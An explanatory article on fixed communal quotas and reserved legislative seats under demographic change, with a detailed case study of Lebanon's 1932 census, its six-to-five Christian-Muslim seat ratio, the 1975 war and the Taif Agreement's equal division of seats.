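# Fixed communal quotas and reserved seats when populations change

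## What it means to fix a group's share of political power

Some constitutions and political agreements promise a named community a set share of power. The promise may cover seats in the legislature, ministries, civil service posts or land, and the community may be a religion, a language group, a race or an indigenous people. Births, deaths, migration and changes of identity alter the size of every community, but the share written in a constitution does not change with them. Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji, New Zealand, Zimbabwe, Mauritius and South Tyrol have all faced the question of whether such a promise holds when a community's numbers change.

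The usual argument for guaranteeing a group a share of power is that it could otherwise be permanently outvoted. In *Conciliatory Institutions and Constitutional Processes in Post-Conflict States*, the political scientist Donald Horowitz imagines a society in which the As are 60 percent of the population, the Bs are 40 percent, and everyone votes for their own group's party. Under almost any fair electoral system, the As would always govern and the Bs would always be in opposition. Horowitz doubts that legal rights alone would protect the Bs for long if they had no share of power. He also assumes that the two groups have the same age structure and rate of natural increase, and that migration does not alter their proportions. He says that no society meets all these conditions. If the proportions change, a guarantee written when the Bs were 40 percent of the population may still be in force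 when they are 20 percent or 55 percent.

### The devices

A reserved seat is a legislative seat that only members of a named community may hold, or that only they may vote to fill. Croatia, for example, reserves seats for its Hungarian and Italian minorities, according to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections. Krook and O'Brien (2010), in *The Politics of Group Representation*, found quotas for minorities in more than thirty countries as of December 2008. These quotas covered anywhere from less than 1 percent of a chamber's seats to, in a few chambers, all of them.

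Rules on who may hold a reserved seat are separate from rules on who may vote for it. If everyone in a district votes, candidates need support from outside their own community. They don't need it under a communal roll, which is a separate list of voters from one community who elect that community's representatives. Muslims, Sikhs and Christians in colonial India had separate electorates of this kind. According to the ACE Project, most countries that tried communal rolls later gave them up because politicians who answered only to their own community had no incentive to compromise with other communities. Rolls drawn up after a war can also make permanent a distribution of voters that ACE Project guidance attributes to ethnic cleansing.

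A fixed quota sets a group's share of seats or posts as a number, in law or by agreement, with no rule for updating it. Bosnia and Herzegovina's upper house, for example, reserves a third of its seats each for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. An indexed quota changes by rule with a census or an electoral roll. India allots seats this way to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, historically its most marginalised groups, according to their population in each state. Indexing shifts the argument to the count, because somebody has to hold the census on time and decide which group each person belongs to.

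Seats alone may achieve little, since a group with 20 percent of them can lose every vote. A minority veto addresses this by letting one group's representatives block certain decisions. For example, a law on school languages might fail unless most of the minority's own deputies support it. The veto does not weaken as the group's share of the population falls, so a community with 4 percent of the people can hold the same veto it held at 40 percent.

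Entrenchment makes a provision impossible to change, or harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority to amend it. Arend Lijphart's *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (1998) recounts the argument of earlier federalism theorists that a guaranteed division of power works well only if neither side can alter it alone and a neutral arbiter can settle disputes about it. The same reasoning applies when power is divided between communities. But entrenchment fixes only the legal text, so the longer a quota stays unchanged, the further a group's guaranteed share of power can drift from its share of the population.

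### Measuring the gap

The representation ratio is a group's share of seats divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means proportional representation, and a ratio above 1 means the group has a larger share of the seats than of the population.

In a hypothetical country of a million people, one community permanently holds 60 of the legislature's 100 seats. At the founding it has 550,000 members, or 55 percent of the population, so the ratio of its seat share to its population share is 60/55, or 1.09. It has one seat for every 9,167 members, while everyone else has one for every 11,250 people, so a member's vote weighs about 1.2 times as much as an outsider's. Few people would revolt over that difference. Two generations later, the total population is the same but the community has shrunk to 350,000. It now has one seat for every 5,833 members, while everyone else has one for every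 16,250 people.

| Group's share of population | Group's share of seats | Group's ratio | Outsiders' ratio | Weight of one member relative to one outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| 45% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| 35% | 60% | 1.71 | 0.62 | 2.8 |

If *s* is the group's share of seats and *p* its share of the population, the last column is (*s*/*p*) divided by ((1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*)). It grows faster than the group's representation ratio because the outsiders' ratio falls at the same time. Over the period, the group's ratio rises by a little more than half and the relative weight of a member's vote more than doubles, without any amendment to the rules.

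The ratio rises smoothly as the community's share of the population falls, but the political effect changes sharply when that share drops below half. A minority of the people then holds a majority of the legislature, and the complaint changes from "they have a few seats too many" to "they rule us". A high ratio need not have that effect, because it measures inequality per head rather than power. Suppose a small community holds 5 percent of the seats and its population share falls from 4 percent to 2. Its ratio doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, well above anything in the table, but it still cannot pass a bill on its own, or block one unless it also has a veto.

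Demographic drift, a change in population shares after a quota is set, can also hurt the group the quota protects. If a small community grows from 4 percent of the population to 10 percent but keeps 5 percent of the seats, its ratio of seat share to population share falls from 1.25 to 0.5. Unless its members can win other seats, the minimum they were guaranteed becomes the most they can hold.

Drafters often set the ratio above 1 on purpose, giving a small group more than its proportional share, because one or two deputies in a large chamber are easy to ignore. The article *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* treats such over-representation as something to justify and to balance against one person, one vote. That balance becomes harder to defend as populations change, because the group's extra weight is no longer the amount agreed to.

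### Power-sharing, with and without named groups

Guaranteed shares are often part of a larger design that Lijphart named consociation. It has four elements: a government that includes all the important groups, as much autonomy as possible for each group, proportionality in representation and appointments, and a formal or informal minority veto on the most vital matters. Lijphart lists eleven countries, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994, whose leaders arrived at roughly this design. Most did so amid great tension, and nearly all without knowing of the earlier cases. He takes this as evidence that the design has a compelling logic for people facing civil strife.

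One of the four elements is proportionality, and a fixed quota stays proportional only while each group's share of the population stays the same. In *Power-Sharing, Ethnic Agnosticism, and Political Pragmatism*, Lijphart (1993) distinguishes systems that pre-determine which groups will share power from systems that let groups determine themselves by organising and winning votes, and he prefers the latter. He argues that proportional representation adjusts each group's power as its boundaries and strength change. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary later gave the two types the names that most of the literature now uses, corporate power-sharing for systems that name the entitled groups in law and liberal power-sharing for systems that give power to whichever groups win votes.

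In a corporate system, as *Constitutionalizing Democracy in Fractured Societies* describes it, voters can choose which member of a group will hold an office, but the settlement fixes which group the office belongs to. In a liberal system, voters decide both. If the invented country had used plain proportional representation, and everyone had kept voting for their own community's party, the shrinking community would have fallen from about 55 seats to about 35 without a constitutional crisis. It would also have lost its majority, the outcome that communities fear when they ask for a guarantee.

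Lijphart's evidence for his preference is weaker than his reasoning. He contrasts the rigid systems of Lebanon and Cyprus with Malaysia's flexible coalition of ethnic parties, which he says "obviously worked much better". Yet Wolff and Cordell, in *Power sharing*, list Malaysia with Lebanon, Cyprus and Fiji among the classic consociations that did not provide long periods of democratic stability. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, denies that Malaysia was a consociation, since it had no grand coalition, minority veto or proportionality. If he is right, the comparison is of little use for judging flexible consociations against rigid ones.

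Corporate consociation "freezes a particular inter-group configuration in time", as McCulloch puts it, but in practice the liberal kind is harder to get parties to accept. Negotiators usually meet when group identities are at their most divisive, and a community that has just come through a war wants its share of power in writing. Flexible settlements can also fail after they are adopted. *Iraq's Constitution of 2005* attributes part of that country's turmoil to a settlement that was both liberal and temporary, and so left Iraq without durable power-sharing at the national level.

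Horowitz argues that consociation, whether corporate or liberal, tends to harden the divisions it is supposed to manage. Parties get a place in government for representing a group, whether or not they have moderated their demands, so they don't need to seek votes from other groups. Leaders who compromise within the coalition risk losing support to rivals from their own community who promise not to. Vetoes then turn ordinary decisions into communal ones. In Northern Ireland, Horowitz writes, even where to put a hospital or a nursery became a question of ethnic policy that took elaborate exchanges to resolve. The majority grows impatient, but the minorities fear any alternative more than they dislike the deadlock, so nobody can end it. Horowitz prefers what he calls centripetal institutions, which reward politicians for winning support outside their own group before the election.

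It is unclear how much of the hardening the system itself causes. Horowitz cites a study of India by Steven Wilkinson in which periods with consociational features tended to have more ethnic violence than periods without them. But politicians turn to these arrangements when relations are already bad, so violence and power-sharing would appear together even if neither caused the other. Horowitz also grants that, with a few exceptions, the recent European cases have kept violence under control. His account of why these systems are so hard to revise is better supported, and it matters more here because a quota that nobody can revise will eventually stop matching the population.

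### How a share goes wrong, and how it ends

A group's share of power can differ from its share of the population for three reasons, and any of them can produce the same ratio between the two shares.

The founders may have set a group's share too high or too low for its population, sometimes deliberately, to secure an agreement, and sometimes because they relied on a bad count. Later population changes may widen or close that gap. A census and a rule for applying it can correct for those changes, but they do not show whether a deliberate bonus was fair.

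The remaining source of mismatch is a change in who counts as a member. In the invented country, the community could grow from 35 percent to 45 percent of the population in a year without any births if a court extended membership to the children of mixed marriages, or if officials let people classify themselves. Depending on the communal roll, either a registration body or the individual decides who is a member, and the ACE Project describes defining membership as full of pitfalls. An indexed quota does not protect against such changes, because it follows whatever definition the count uses.

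Stojanovic (2018) examined six corporate systems (Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Burundi, Lebanon, Northern Ireland and South Tyrol) and found that all of them had citizens who belonged to none of the main groups and were typically marginalised in politics. Where a constitution divides every seat among named communities, the representation ratio of these "Others" is zero, however many there are. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 14 votes to 3 that Bosnia's constitution contained discriminatory provisions. The country's electoral rules barred Others from the presidency.

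A mismatch between a group's guaranteed share of power and its share of the population does not by itself end the guarantee, and some guarantees fail before the population has changed much. Horowitz counted 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. About 20 of them adopted some form of power-sharing in central government, by a generous definition, and only nine of those arrangements lasted more than five years. His count covers power-sharing in general, of which fixed quotas are only one part, but it suggests that survival is unusual.

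The people whom a guarantee excludes or under-represents may overturn it, by vote or by force. Horowitz argues that majorities tend to accept such limits while they are weak and to resent them once they recover, which suggests a bargaining explanation of breakdown. The protected group may also overturn the constitutional order that protects it. Reserved seats do not guarantee control of the government, so a community that commands the army may decide after losing an election that its seats are not enough.

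A guarantee may also lapse or lose its effect. South Africa's interim constitution of 1994 gave minorities a few guarantees that were in effect temporary. In the Netherlands and Austria, secularisation and a growing middle class after the Second World War broke up the closed religious and class communities that power-sharing had served, and voters drifted away from their communities' traditional parties. Horowitz doubts that ethnic communities will fade in the same way, since people are born into them. International election standards, as the Carter Center summarises them, favour ending special measures for disadvantaged groups once those measures have met their objectives. A majority and a protected minority will seldom agree on when that has happened.

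## Lebanon, 1932 to 1989: seats based on one census

From 1943 to 1989, Lebanon gave Christians six parliamentary seats for every five it gave Muslims, and no government held a census during that period. The latest count by religion was from 1932, when France ruled the country under a League of Nations mandate. That census produced several totals, and the Christian share ranged from half to almost three-fifths depending on which emigrants were included, though many accounts treat the six to five ratio as a direct result of the census.

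France created Lebanon in 1920 by joining the coastal cities, the Bekaa plain and the south to Mount Lebanon, a former Ottoman province. At least two-thirds of Mount Lebanon's people were Christian, and the largest Christian group was the Maronites, whose eastern church is in communion with Rome. Most of the added districts had Muslim majorities, so the enlarged state was about half Christian and half Muslim. Roughly a quarter of Mount Lebanon's people had emigrated since the late nineteenth century, as the local silk industry declined. Most went to the Americas, and the great majority were Christian. Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, traces the long argument over whether the emigrants still belonged to the population.

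### Who counted as Lebanese

In a first census in 1921, French officials compromised by including only the emigrants who paid taxes in Lebanon, about two in five. This raised the Christian share from 50.8 percent of residents to 53.4 percent of the total. Muslim leaders who wanted union with Syria called for a boycott of the census and disputed its results. A decade later, other Muslim notables supported a new census. Abdallah Beyhum, a Sunni deputy, introduced bills for one, hoping it would lead to a more even division of power, and the necessary laws passed in late 1931.

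Officials carried out a somewhat disorderly census in early 1932. *Lebanese Politics of Nationality and Emigration* (Jaulin, 2006) reports that they relied on what families in Lebanon declared, so people may have reported relatives who had been abroad for decades. One Muslim leader urged Shia to register as Sunnis, along with Druze, a separate religious community that Lebanese quotas treat as Muslim. Another Muslim leader wanted officials to list him as a Syrian. Afterwards the Maronite patriarch complained that Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians had been registered as Lebanese, and Muslim leaders made the same complaint about Armenian refugees.

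The emigrants raised a legal problem as well. Lebanese nationality had existed only since 30 August 1924, and anyone who left earlier had left as an Ottoman subject. The Treaty of Lausanne of 1923 gave such people two years to opt for the nationality of their country of origin. The census officials therefore sorted emigrants by whether they had left before or after August 1924, and by whether they paid taxes. These categories allow several different totals:

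| Who is included | Total | Christian share | Christian seats in a chamber of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 793,396 | 50.0% | 27.9 |
| Residents, plus emigrants who left after August 1924 | 861,399 | 52.5% | 29.2 |
| The government's figures for dividing public posts | 875,252 | 53.3% | 29.7 |
| Residents, plus all registered emigrants | 1,048,383 | 58.5% | 32.5 |

The last column divides 55 seats, the size of the chamber elected in 1943, in proportion to the numbers of Christians and Muslims, ignoring the 1 percent or so who were neither. A six-to-five ratio would give Christians 30 seats. The government's figures come closest to that, while the resident population would give them 28. Other publications put the largest total at about 1,046,000 and the Christian share at up to 59.2 percent. Monthly Magazine's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* gives the 59.2 percent figure, apparently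 by adding unspecified "minorities" to the Christians.

Among residents, Christians outnumbered everyone else combined by only 496 people. Without the 7,667 residents who were temporarily away, the Christian share drops just below half. About 32,000 of the Christian residents belonged to the two Armenian churches, and without them Muslims would have outnumbered the remaining Christians by more than 21,000. The decision to register Armenian refugees as Lebanese may have been enough to determine which religion came first. Later writers often overlooked how close the result was. *Religious Groups In Lebanon* (1980), for example, gives the resident population of about 793,000 as the total, with a Christian majority of six to five.

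Maktabi (1999), in *The Lebanese census of 1932 revisited*, goes further and argues that Muslims were the majority from the country's creation. If so, there was "no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance", a line quoted in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement*. Much of the argument concerns people whom the officials left out. In passages quoted by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, Maktabi describes an unknown number who had lived in Lebanon for generations but were not counted as Lebanese. Under Decree 8837, which set the rules, Bedouin counted only if they normally spent more than six months of the year in the country, and many Sunni Bedouin could not prove this.

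Nobody knows how many people these rules excluded, so Maktabi's majority is plausible but unproven. It would not have taken many, because Christian residents outnumbered Muslim residents by only 10,477.

Jaulin disputes Maktabi's claim that the census law allowed emigrants to become Lebanese without having opted for the nationality. According to Jaulin, the decree provided for registering those who had opted. Jaulin may be right about the law, but officials may not have followed it. In an earlier paper, Jaulin considered two explanations for the 187,000 registered emigrants who had left before August 1924. Either all of them had opted, or only the 60,000 taxpayers had certainly done so and relatives had registered many of the others. Jaulin judged the second more likely. If so, the total of more than a million and the corresponding Christian share of 58.5 percent both count many people who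 had never asked to be Lebanese.

### The bargain of 1943

The division of power remained in dispute after the census. Emile Eddé, a Maronite candidate for president, responded to the results by proposing to give the mostly Muslim city of Tripoli to Syria, which would have restored a large Christian majority. When the French withdrew their support for him, Eddé backed the Muslim speaker of the chamber, Mohammad al-Jisr, to block a rival. No law barred a Muslim from the presidency. The French High Commissioner feared a Muslim would win, so he postponed the election and suspended the constitution.

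President Charles Debbas then reduced the emigrants' weight to draw Muslim leaders into Lebanese politics. Emigrants who had left before August 1924 now had to return permanently to become citizens, and under a 1934 electoral law only taxpaying emigrants counted towards the division of seats. Eddé, who became president in 1936, got round the return requirement by reopening the citizenship option for a year.

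The dispute reached a crisis in 1943, when Ayoub Tabet, whom the French had appointed to organise elections, added every emigrant who had opted for Lebanese nationality to the electorate. Of these roughly 160,000 emigrants, 88 percent were Christian. Tabet allotted 32 seats to Christians and 22 to Muslims, compared with 22 and 20 in the previous chamber. Muslim leaders threatened a boycott and appealed to Egypt and Iraq. The Egyptian prime minister and the French representative agreed on 29 to 24, which matched Tabet's figures without the emigrants he had added. Edward Spears, the British representative, then suggested six to five, or 30 to 25, until a new census could settle whether the emigrants belonged to the population.

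That same summer Bishara al-Khoury, a Maronite, and Riad al-Sulh, a Sunni, reached the wider understanding known as the National Pact. Christians would give up French protection and Muslims would give up union with Syria. Khoury became president and Sulh prime minister. Traboulsi (2012) points out in *A History of Modern Lebanon* that the new republic therefore had two founding texts, one of them the unwritten pact. The only written trace of the pact is a policy statement that Sulh made in October 1943.

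The pact gave the presidency to a Maronite, the premiership to a Sunni and the post of speaker to a Shia. These allocations were customary, but the president's powers were written in the constitution. The president could choose and dismiss the prime minister and other ministers, veto bills and dissolve parliament, and was accountable for official acts only in cases of high treason or a breach of the constitution. The constitution also contained the general principle that communities should share public posts, but it set no ratio. This principle was in an article from 1926 that the French High Commissioner at the time had regarded as transitional.

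The ratio of six Christian seats to five Muslim seats was a custom, which each electoral law put into actual seat numbers. Parliament had 44 seats before the 1957 election and 66 after it, and a 1960 law raised the number to 99, with 54 for Christians and 45 for Muslims. All these totals are multiples of eleven so that the seats would divide exactly six to five. A simple majority could have changed the ratio by passing a new electoral law, but it lasted for 46 years because politicians feared what might follow if they reopened the question.

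These were reserved seats without communal rolls, so Muslims helped to choose many of the Christian deputies, and Christians many of the Muslim ones.

### Drift without a count

Khoury kept postponing the new census. In 1946 the Najjada, a Sunni movement, pressed for one, and Pierre Gemayel, leader of the mainly Maronite Phalange party, replied that it would have to include the emigrants. Khoury said that reopening the ratio was out of the question, given the outcry Tabet had caused. According to Country Studies, a US Library of Congress series, the government avoided a full count because of the delicate balance between the sects, and Maronites above all feared that a Muslim majority would end their privileges.

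The government published population estimates instead of holding a new census. The 1956 estimate put Christians at 54 percent of the population, almost exactly their share of the seats. It came from the records of a welfare programme that tended to miss Muslims living far from Beirut, and critics attacked it for that. After the 1950s the statistical office stopped breaking its totals down by sect.

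Lebanon's population clearly shifted towards Muslims, though the size of the shift is uncertain. The citizens' register, which includes emigrants, allows a rough comparison between 1932 and 2006. Over that period the number of registered Shia grew eightfold and the number of Sunnis almost sevenfold, while the number of Maronites grew about two and a half times. Monthly Magazine, which published these figures, reports faster Maronite growth because its 1932 starting number leaves out Maronites living abroad. It attributes the difference between the communities largely to higher Muslim birth rates. A mass naturalisation in 1994, mostly of Muslims, accounts for a small part of it. Emigration also continued, at about 8,600 people a year in the 1960s and 10,000 in the early 1970s.

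Governments also directly changed who held citizenship. From 1952 to 1958 President Camille Chamoun reopened the option of citizenship for descendants of emigrants. Another 100,000 people became citizens between 1958 and 1975, including 88,000 Egyptians of Lebanese origin. Most of the Palestinians who had fled to Lebanon in 1948 remained stateless, but some, mainly Christians and members of the middle class, obtained citizenship.

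The Shia probably lost most from the frozen shares. They had 19 of the 99 seats, almost exactly matching their share of residents in 1932, for a representation ratio of about 1. A CIA estimate for 1986 put them at 41 percent of the population, which would cut the ratio to less than 0.5. The same estimate put the main Christian churches at 24 percent combined, against 54.5 percent of the seats. These numbers are hard to take at face value, because the estimate's figures for the main communities leave just 1 percent for everyone else, including the Armenians, who had made up 4 percent of residents in 1932. The citizens' register also still showed Christians at 35 percent twenty years after the estimate. Christians had very likely become a minority of residents before the war began in 1975, but nobody can say by how much.

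### The crisis of 1958

In the late 1950s, Patriarch Ma'ushi, the head of the Maronite church, told the American ambassador that Christians were a minority who held the best posts and pretended to be a majority. He wanted Muslims to get as many administrative posts as possible without delay.

The fighting that broke out in 1958 had more to do with President Chamoun than with the ratio. He had aligned Lebanon with the United States while many Lebanese, especially Muslims, admired Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Arab nationalist president of Egypt. In 1957 the CIA paid for an election in which Muslims received their full quota of deputies, but several leading Muslim politicians and the Druze leader Kamal Jumblatt lost their seats. Chamoun then refused to deny that he wanted a second term. Half of the 85 opposition figures who met in March 1958 to resist a second term were Christians, and the patriarch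 also opposed Chamoun.

Within two months of the first fighting in May, the rebels held three-quarters of the country. The army commander, Fuad Shihab, tried to contain the revolt rather than crush it, partly because the army drew its soldiers from all the sects and might have split. American marines landed in July, a day after a coup in Iraq, and parliament elected Shihab president. After more sectarian violence, the two sides agreed on a cabinet of two Christians and two Muslims. They left the parliamentary ratio at six to five.

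### What caused the war of 1975?

By the early 1970s several groups wanted to change the system in different ways. Sunni politicians asked for an equal division of seats and a stronger prime minister. In 1973 the prime minister, Saeb Salam, resigned when the president refused his demand to dismiss the army commander after an Israeli raid on Beirut. Musa al-Sadr, a Shia cleric, organised a movement for the neglected south and the Bekaa. Jumblatt led an alliance of leftist and Arab nationalist parties. A few months into the war, the alliance called for an end to sectarian seats and for proportional representation in a single national constituency.

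Scholars disagree about how far the frozen shares led to the war. In *Debating Lebanon's Power-Sharing Model*, Fakhoury (2014) describes one group who hold that rigid quotas became a major catalyst for the war because they could not adjust to population changes. Another group blames outside forces, especially the Arab-Israeli conflict and the Palestinian presence, and thinks power-sharing had served Lebanon fairly well. Fakhoury finds it hard to tell from this literature whether the domestic and foreign conflicts contributed to each other.

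The timing of the war is a strong argument against blaming the ratio. Populations shift slowly, and the ratio had been out of line for years, but the number of armed Palestinians had grown quickly. A 1969 agreement in Cairo allowed Palestinian fighters to operate against Israel from Lebanese soil, and after Jordan expelled the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1970 and 1971, Lebanon became its main base. Israel retaliated against villages in the south. The Phalange and other Christian parties wanted the state to disarm the Palestinians, while the left and many Muslims supported them. The war began in April 1975, when Phalangist gunmen killed Palestinians on a bus in a Beirut suburb after a shooting outside a church.

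A dispute over parliamentary seats explains little of the course the war then took. Foreign states kept the war going, and their alliances did not follow religious lines. In June 1976 Syria, a mainly Muslim country, sent its army in against the Palestinians and the Lebanese left, and saved the Christian militias from probable defeat. Israel invaded in 1978 and 1982. Later in the war, some of the worst fighting took place inside communities, between rival Shia militias and between rival Maronite forces.

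Inequality may have mattered more than the parliamentary ratio to many of the Lebanese who joined the militias. Traboulsi reports an annual income per head of $803 in Beirut and $151 in the south. Nearly two-thirds of the country's doctors worked in Beirut and only 5.5 percent in the south, where 18 percent of the population lived. About 400,000 of Beirut's million inhabitants lived in a belt of poor suburbs that also contained Palestinian camps. Shia families had moved there in large numbers as small farms failed and Israeli raids emptied their villages. Religion and class overlapped. Christians owned about two-thirds of industrial firms and three-quarters of commercial ones, while about three-quarters of industrial workers were Muslims. A different ratio in parliament would not have directly changed any of this. Quotas did cause resentment in the civil service, where a growing number of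 graduates from every sect were competing for jobs.

The Christian majority in parliament mattered less than one might expect, because deputies did not vote as two religious blocs. Suleiman Franjieh won the presidency in 1970 by a single vote, which he owed to Jumblatt, a Druze and a leader of the left. The presidency was a more serious grievance, because it was in effect a fixed quota of 100 percent and carried powers that no number of Muslim deputies could match. It also affected how the state responded to the crisis. Many Muslims regarded the army as an instrument of the Maronite president, and in 1975 the Sunni prime minister, Rashid Karami, resisted sending it to stop the fighting, which left the militias with far less to fear.

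The frozen ratio was a real grievance and a visible sign that the state would not acknowledge how its population had changed, but the claim that it caused the war is too strong. The Palestinian conflict explains much better when the war began, and foreign intervention explains much better how long it lasted. Power-sharing contributed mainly through the presidency and the paralysis of the army.

### Changing the ratio in wartime

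The ratio was one of the first things Christian leaders offered to give up in the war, which supports this reading. In February 1976, ten months after the fighting began, President Franjieh announced the Constitutional Document, a set of reforms he had worked out with Syria. It would have divided parliament equally between Christians and Muslims, let the deputies choose the prime minister and ended sectarian quotas in the civil service below the top grade. It would also have confirmed in writing that the president was a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker a Shia.

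Jumblatt rejected the document, which suggests that the six-to-five ratio was not the main issue in the war. His alliance wanted to abolish the sectarian system, and the document would have put one of that system's unwritten customs in writing. The alliance was also winning on the battlefield and had little reason to settle for half the seats. The army was already breaking up, and in March a general went on television to demand the president's resignation. The document never took effect.

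The main leaders met in Lausanne in 1984 but reached no constitutional agreement. Franjieh, by then an ally of Syria and an opponent of the government, refused to accept any reduction in the president's powers.

Syria tried again through the militias. In December 1985 the leaders of the three strongest, Elie Hobeika for the Maronites, Nabih Berri for the Shia and Walid Jumblatt for the Druze, signed the Tripartite Agreement in Damascus. It provided for equal numbers of Christian and Muslim deputies during a transition, after which sectarian representation would end. It also moved much of the president's power to the cabinet and tied Lebanon closely to Syria in foreign policy and defence. No Sunni leader signed it. President Amin Gemayel opposed it, and in January 1986 Samir Geagea, a rival commander in Hobeika's militia, drove Hobeika out of east Beirut. The agreement collapsed within three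 weeks. In 1989, at Taif in Saudi Arabia, Lebanese deputies finally agreed to replace the six-to-five ratio with the equal division that Franjieh had announced thirteen years earlier.

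## Lebanon since 1989: equal halves and no new census

The Taif Agreement gave Muslims an equal share of parliament without taking a seat from any Christian community. The old chamber had 99 seats, split six to five in favor of Christians, and Taif added nine Muslim seats to make 108, divided equally. Sixty-two surviving deputies from the parliament elected in 1972 negotiated the agreement in Saudi Arabia in October 1989, because the war had made Beirut too dangerous. In September 1990 parliament wrote its main political terms into the constitution. General Michel Aoun, who led one of two rival governments, had rejected the agreement because it set no date for a full Syrian withdrawal. Syrian forces drove him from the presidential palace in October 1990.

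In 1992, before the first post-war election, a new electoral law favoured by Syria's allies raised the number of seats from 108 to 128, with 64 each for Christians and Muslims. Most Christians boycotted the vote in protest at the continued Syrian presence, but the quota meant that every Christian seat was still filled. One Maronite candidate in Jbeil won a seat with 41 votes.

### What Taif changed

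Article 24 of the constitution requires equal seats for Christians and Muslims, whereas the earlier six-to-five ratio was set by custom. It also requires proportional shares for the sects within each half and for the regions. Sunnis and Shia have 27 seats each, the Druze eight and the Alawites, a small community concentrated in the north, two. Among Christians, the Maronites have 34, the Greek Orthodox 14 and the Greek Catholics eight, and smaller churches share the other eight. Nobody can check whether the shares within each half are proportional, because Lebanon still has no census by sect.

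The changes to the presidency mattered at least as much as the new ratio. The president must now consult the deputies and appoint the prime minister they prefer, and executive power belongs to the cabinet as a body. The president may attend cabinet meetings but has no vote. By custom the president is still a Maronite, so Christians kept the office but lost much of its power. The Shia speaker also gained, because the term rose from one year to four.

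Article 65 requires the cabinet to decide by consensus or, failing that, by majority. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the budget, war and peace, the electoral law and senior appointments, need the approval of two-thirds of the ministers. Cabinets are normally half Christian and half Muslim, so neither half can take such a decision alone. A cabinet also falls if it loses more than a third of its members. A third of the ministers plus one can therefore block a major decision or, by resigning together, bring the government down. Lebanese politicians call this the blocking third and have spent many months bargaining over it.

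### The promises nobody kept

Taif presented equal halves as temporary. Article 95 requires the first parliament elected on that basis to begin abolishing political sectarianism and to form a national committee, under the president, to propose the steps. Article 24 keeps the halves only until parliament passes an electoral law "outside the sectarian restriction". Article 22 provides for a Senate once Lebanon has elected a chamber on a non-sectarian basis. All the religious communities would have seats in the Senate, and its authority would cover only "major national issues".

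More than three decades later, Lebanon has no Senate and no non-sectarian electoral law, and the national committee has never done its work. Nabih Berri, the Shia speaker since 1992, called for the committee again in 2009 and 2010, and most Christian leaders objected. None of these provisions has a deadline or a penalty for delay, and the deputies who would have to act on them owe their seats to the quota.

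In the civil service, Article 95 kept the top grade split equally between Christians and Muslims, barred reserving any particular post in it for a particular sect, and ended sectarian allocation in the grades below. In practice, senior posts still belong to particular sects by custom. Appointments to the lower grades are supposed to depend on merit, but in the late 2010s the state failed to appoint forest guards who had passed the official examination because Christian politicians complained that too few of them were Christian.

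Taif also provided for decentralisation, which has not happened, and for the disbanding of all militias within six months. Most militias gave up their heavy weapons. Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Shia party and armed movement, kept its arms, which it justified as resistance to the Israeli occupation of the south, which ended in 2000.

### How far the halves are from the population

Statistics Lebanon, a Beirut research firm whose figures the US State Department has used in its religious freedom reports, estimates that about 32 percent of citizens are Christian, 32 percent Sunni, 31.3 percent Shia and 3.1 percent Druze, with Alawites and Ismailis making up the rest. It estimates that just over half of the Christians are Maronite and a quarter are Greek Orthodox. The table shows each group's share of the 128 seats divided by its estimated share of citizens.

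| Group | Seats | Share of seats | Estimated share of citizens | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Christians | 64 | 50.0% | 32.0% | 1.56 |
| Maronites | 34 | 26.6% | 16.8% | 1.58 |
| Greek Orthodox | 14 | 10.9% | 8.0% | 1.37 |
| All Muslims, including Druze | 64 | 50.0% | 68.0% | 0.74 |
| Sunnis | 27 | 21.1% | 32.0% | 0.66 |
| Shia | 27 | 21.1% | 31.3% | 0.67 |
| Druze | 8 | 6.3% | 3.1% | 2.02 |

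On these figures, a Christian citizen has about 2.1 times the weight of a Muslim one. The Druze ratio is the least reliable in the table, since other estimates put the Druze at about 5 percent, which would lower their ratio to 1.25. No plausible error in the figures would close the gap between the Maronite ratio and the Sunni and Shia ratios.

The voter rolls support the general picture. Lebanon automatically registers citizens to vote when they turn 21, using civil registers that record a sect for nearly everyone. Christians have made up somewhat more than a third of the rolls in recent elections. Their share of the population as a whole is probably lower, because the rolls leave out children and Muslim families have on average been larger.

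The rolls are a poor guide to who lives in Lebanon. They include emigrants and their descendants, many of whom have never lived there, and some people who have died. They place voters in the town their family comes from, so a family that moved to Beirut's suburbs three generations ago may still vote in a southern village. A woman's registration moves to her husband's town when she marries. The rolls record the sect people inherit, whatever they believe, though since 2009 citizens have been able to have it removed from the register. They leave out more than a million Syrian and Palestinian refugees, most of them Muslim.

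The electoral rolls show how unequal the districts are. In 2022 they listed about 3.97 million registered voters, an average of 31,000 per seat. The eastern district of Beirut, where all eight seats are reserved for Christian communities, had about 135,000 voters, or 17,000 per seat. The district of Tyre and Zahrani in the south, where six of the seven seats are reserved for Shia, had more than 300,000, or at least 42,000 per seat.

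Voters of other sects still help to fill the Christian seats, so neither set of numbers measures how much control Christians have over them. An electoral law from 2000, drawn up under Syrian supervision, joined the Maronite mountain town of Bcharre to a much larger, mostly Sunni area, which gave Sunni voters the most influence over who became Bcharre's Maronite deputies. Christian parties spent years trying to undo such arrangements. In 2013 several of them backed a bill for communal rolls, under which each sect would elect only its own deputies, but it never became law. The present law, from 2017, uses proportional representation in fifteen districts and gives each voter one preference vote for a candidate, which makes it easier for a concentrated minority to choose its own deputies. It probably increased Christian voters' influence while keeping the number of Christian seats at 64.

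### Why the halves have lasted

Critics could object that the six-to-five ratio rested on outdated numbers, but an equal split does not depend on a count. Its defenders describe it as a pact between two partners, whose shares stay equal even if one community shrinks. Rafic Hariri, the Sunni businessman who was prime minister for most of the period from 1992 to 2004, used to tell Christians that Muslims had "stopped counting". His son Saad, also a prime minister, repeated the assurance. Either man could have withdrawn it, but it gave Christians reason to believe that the leading Sunni politicians would not use demography against them. An official census would have made the assurance much harder to keep.

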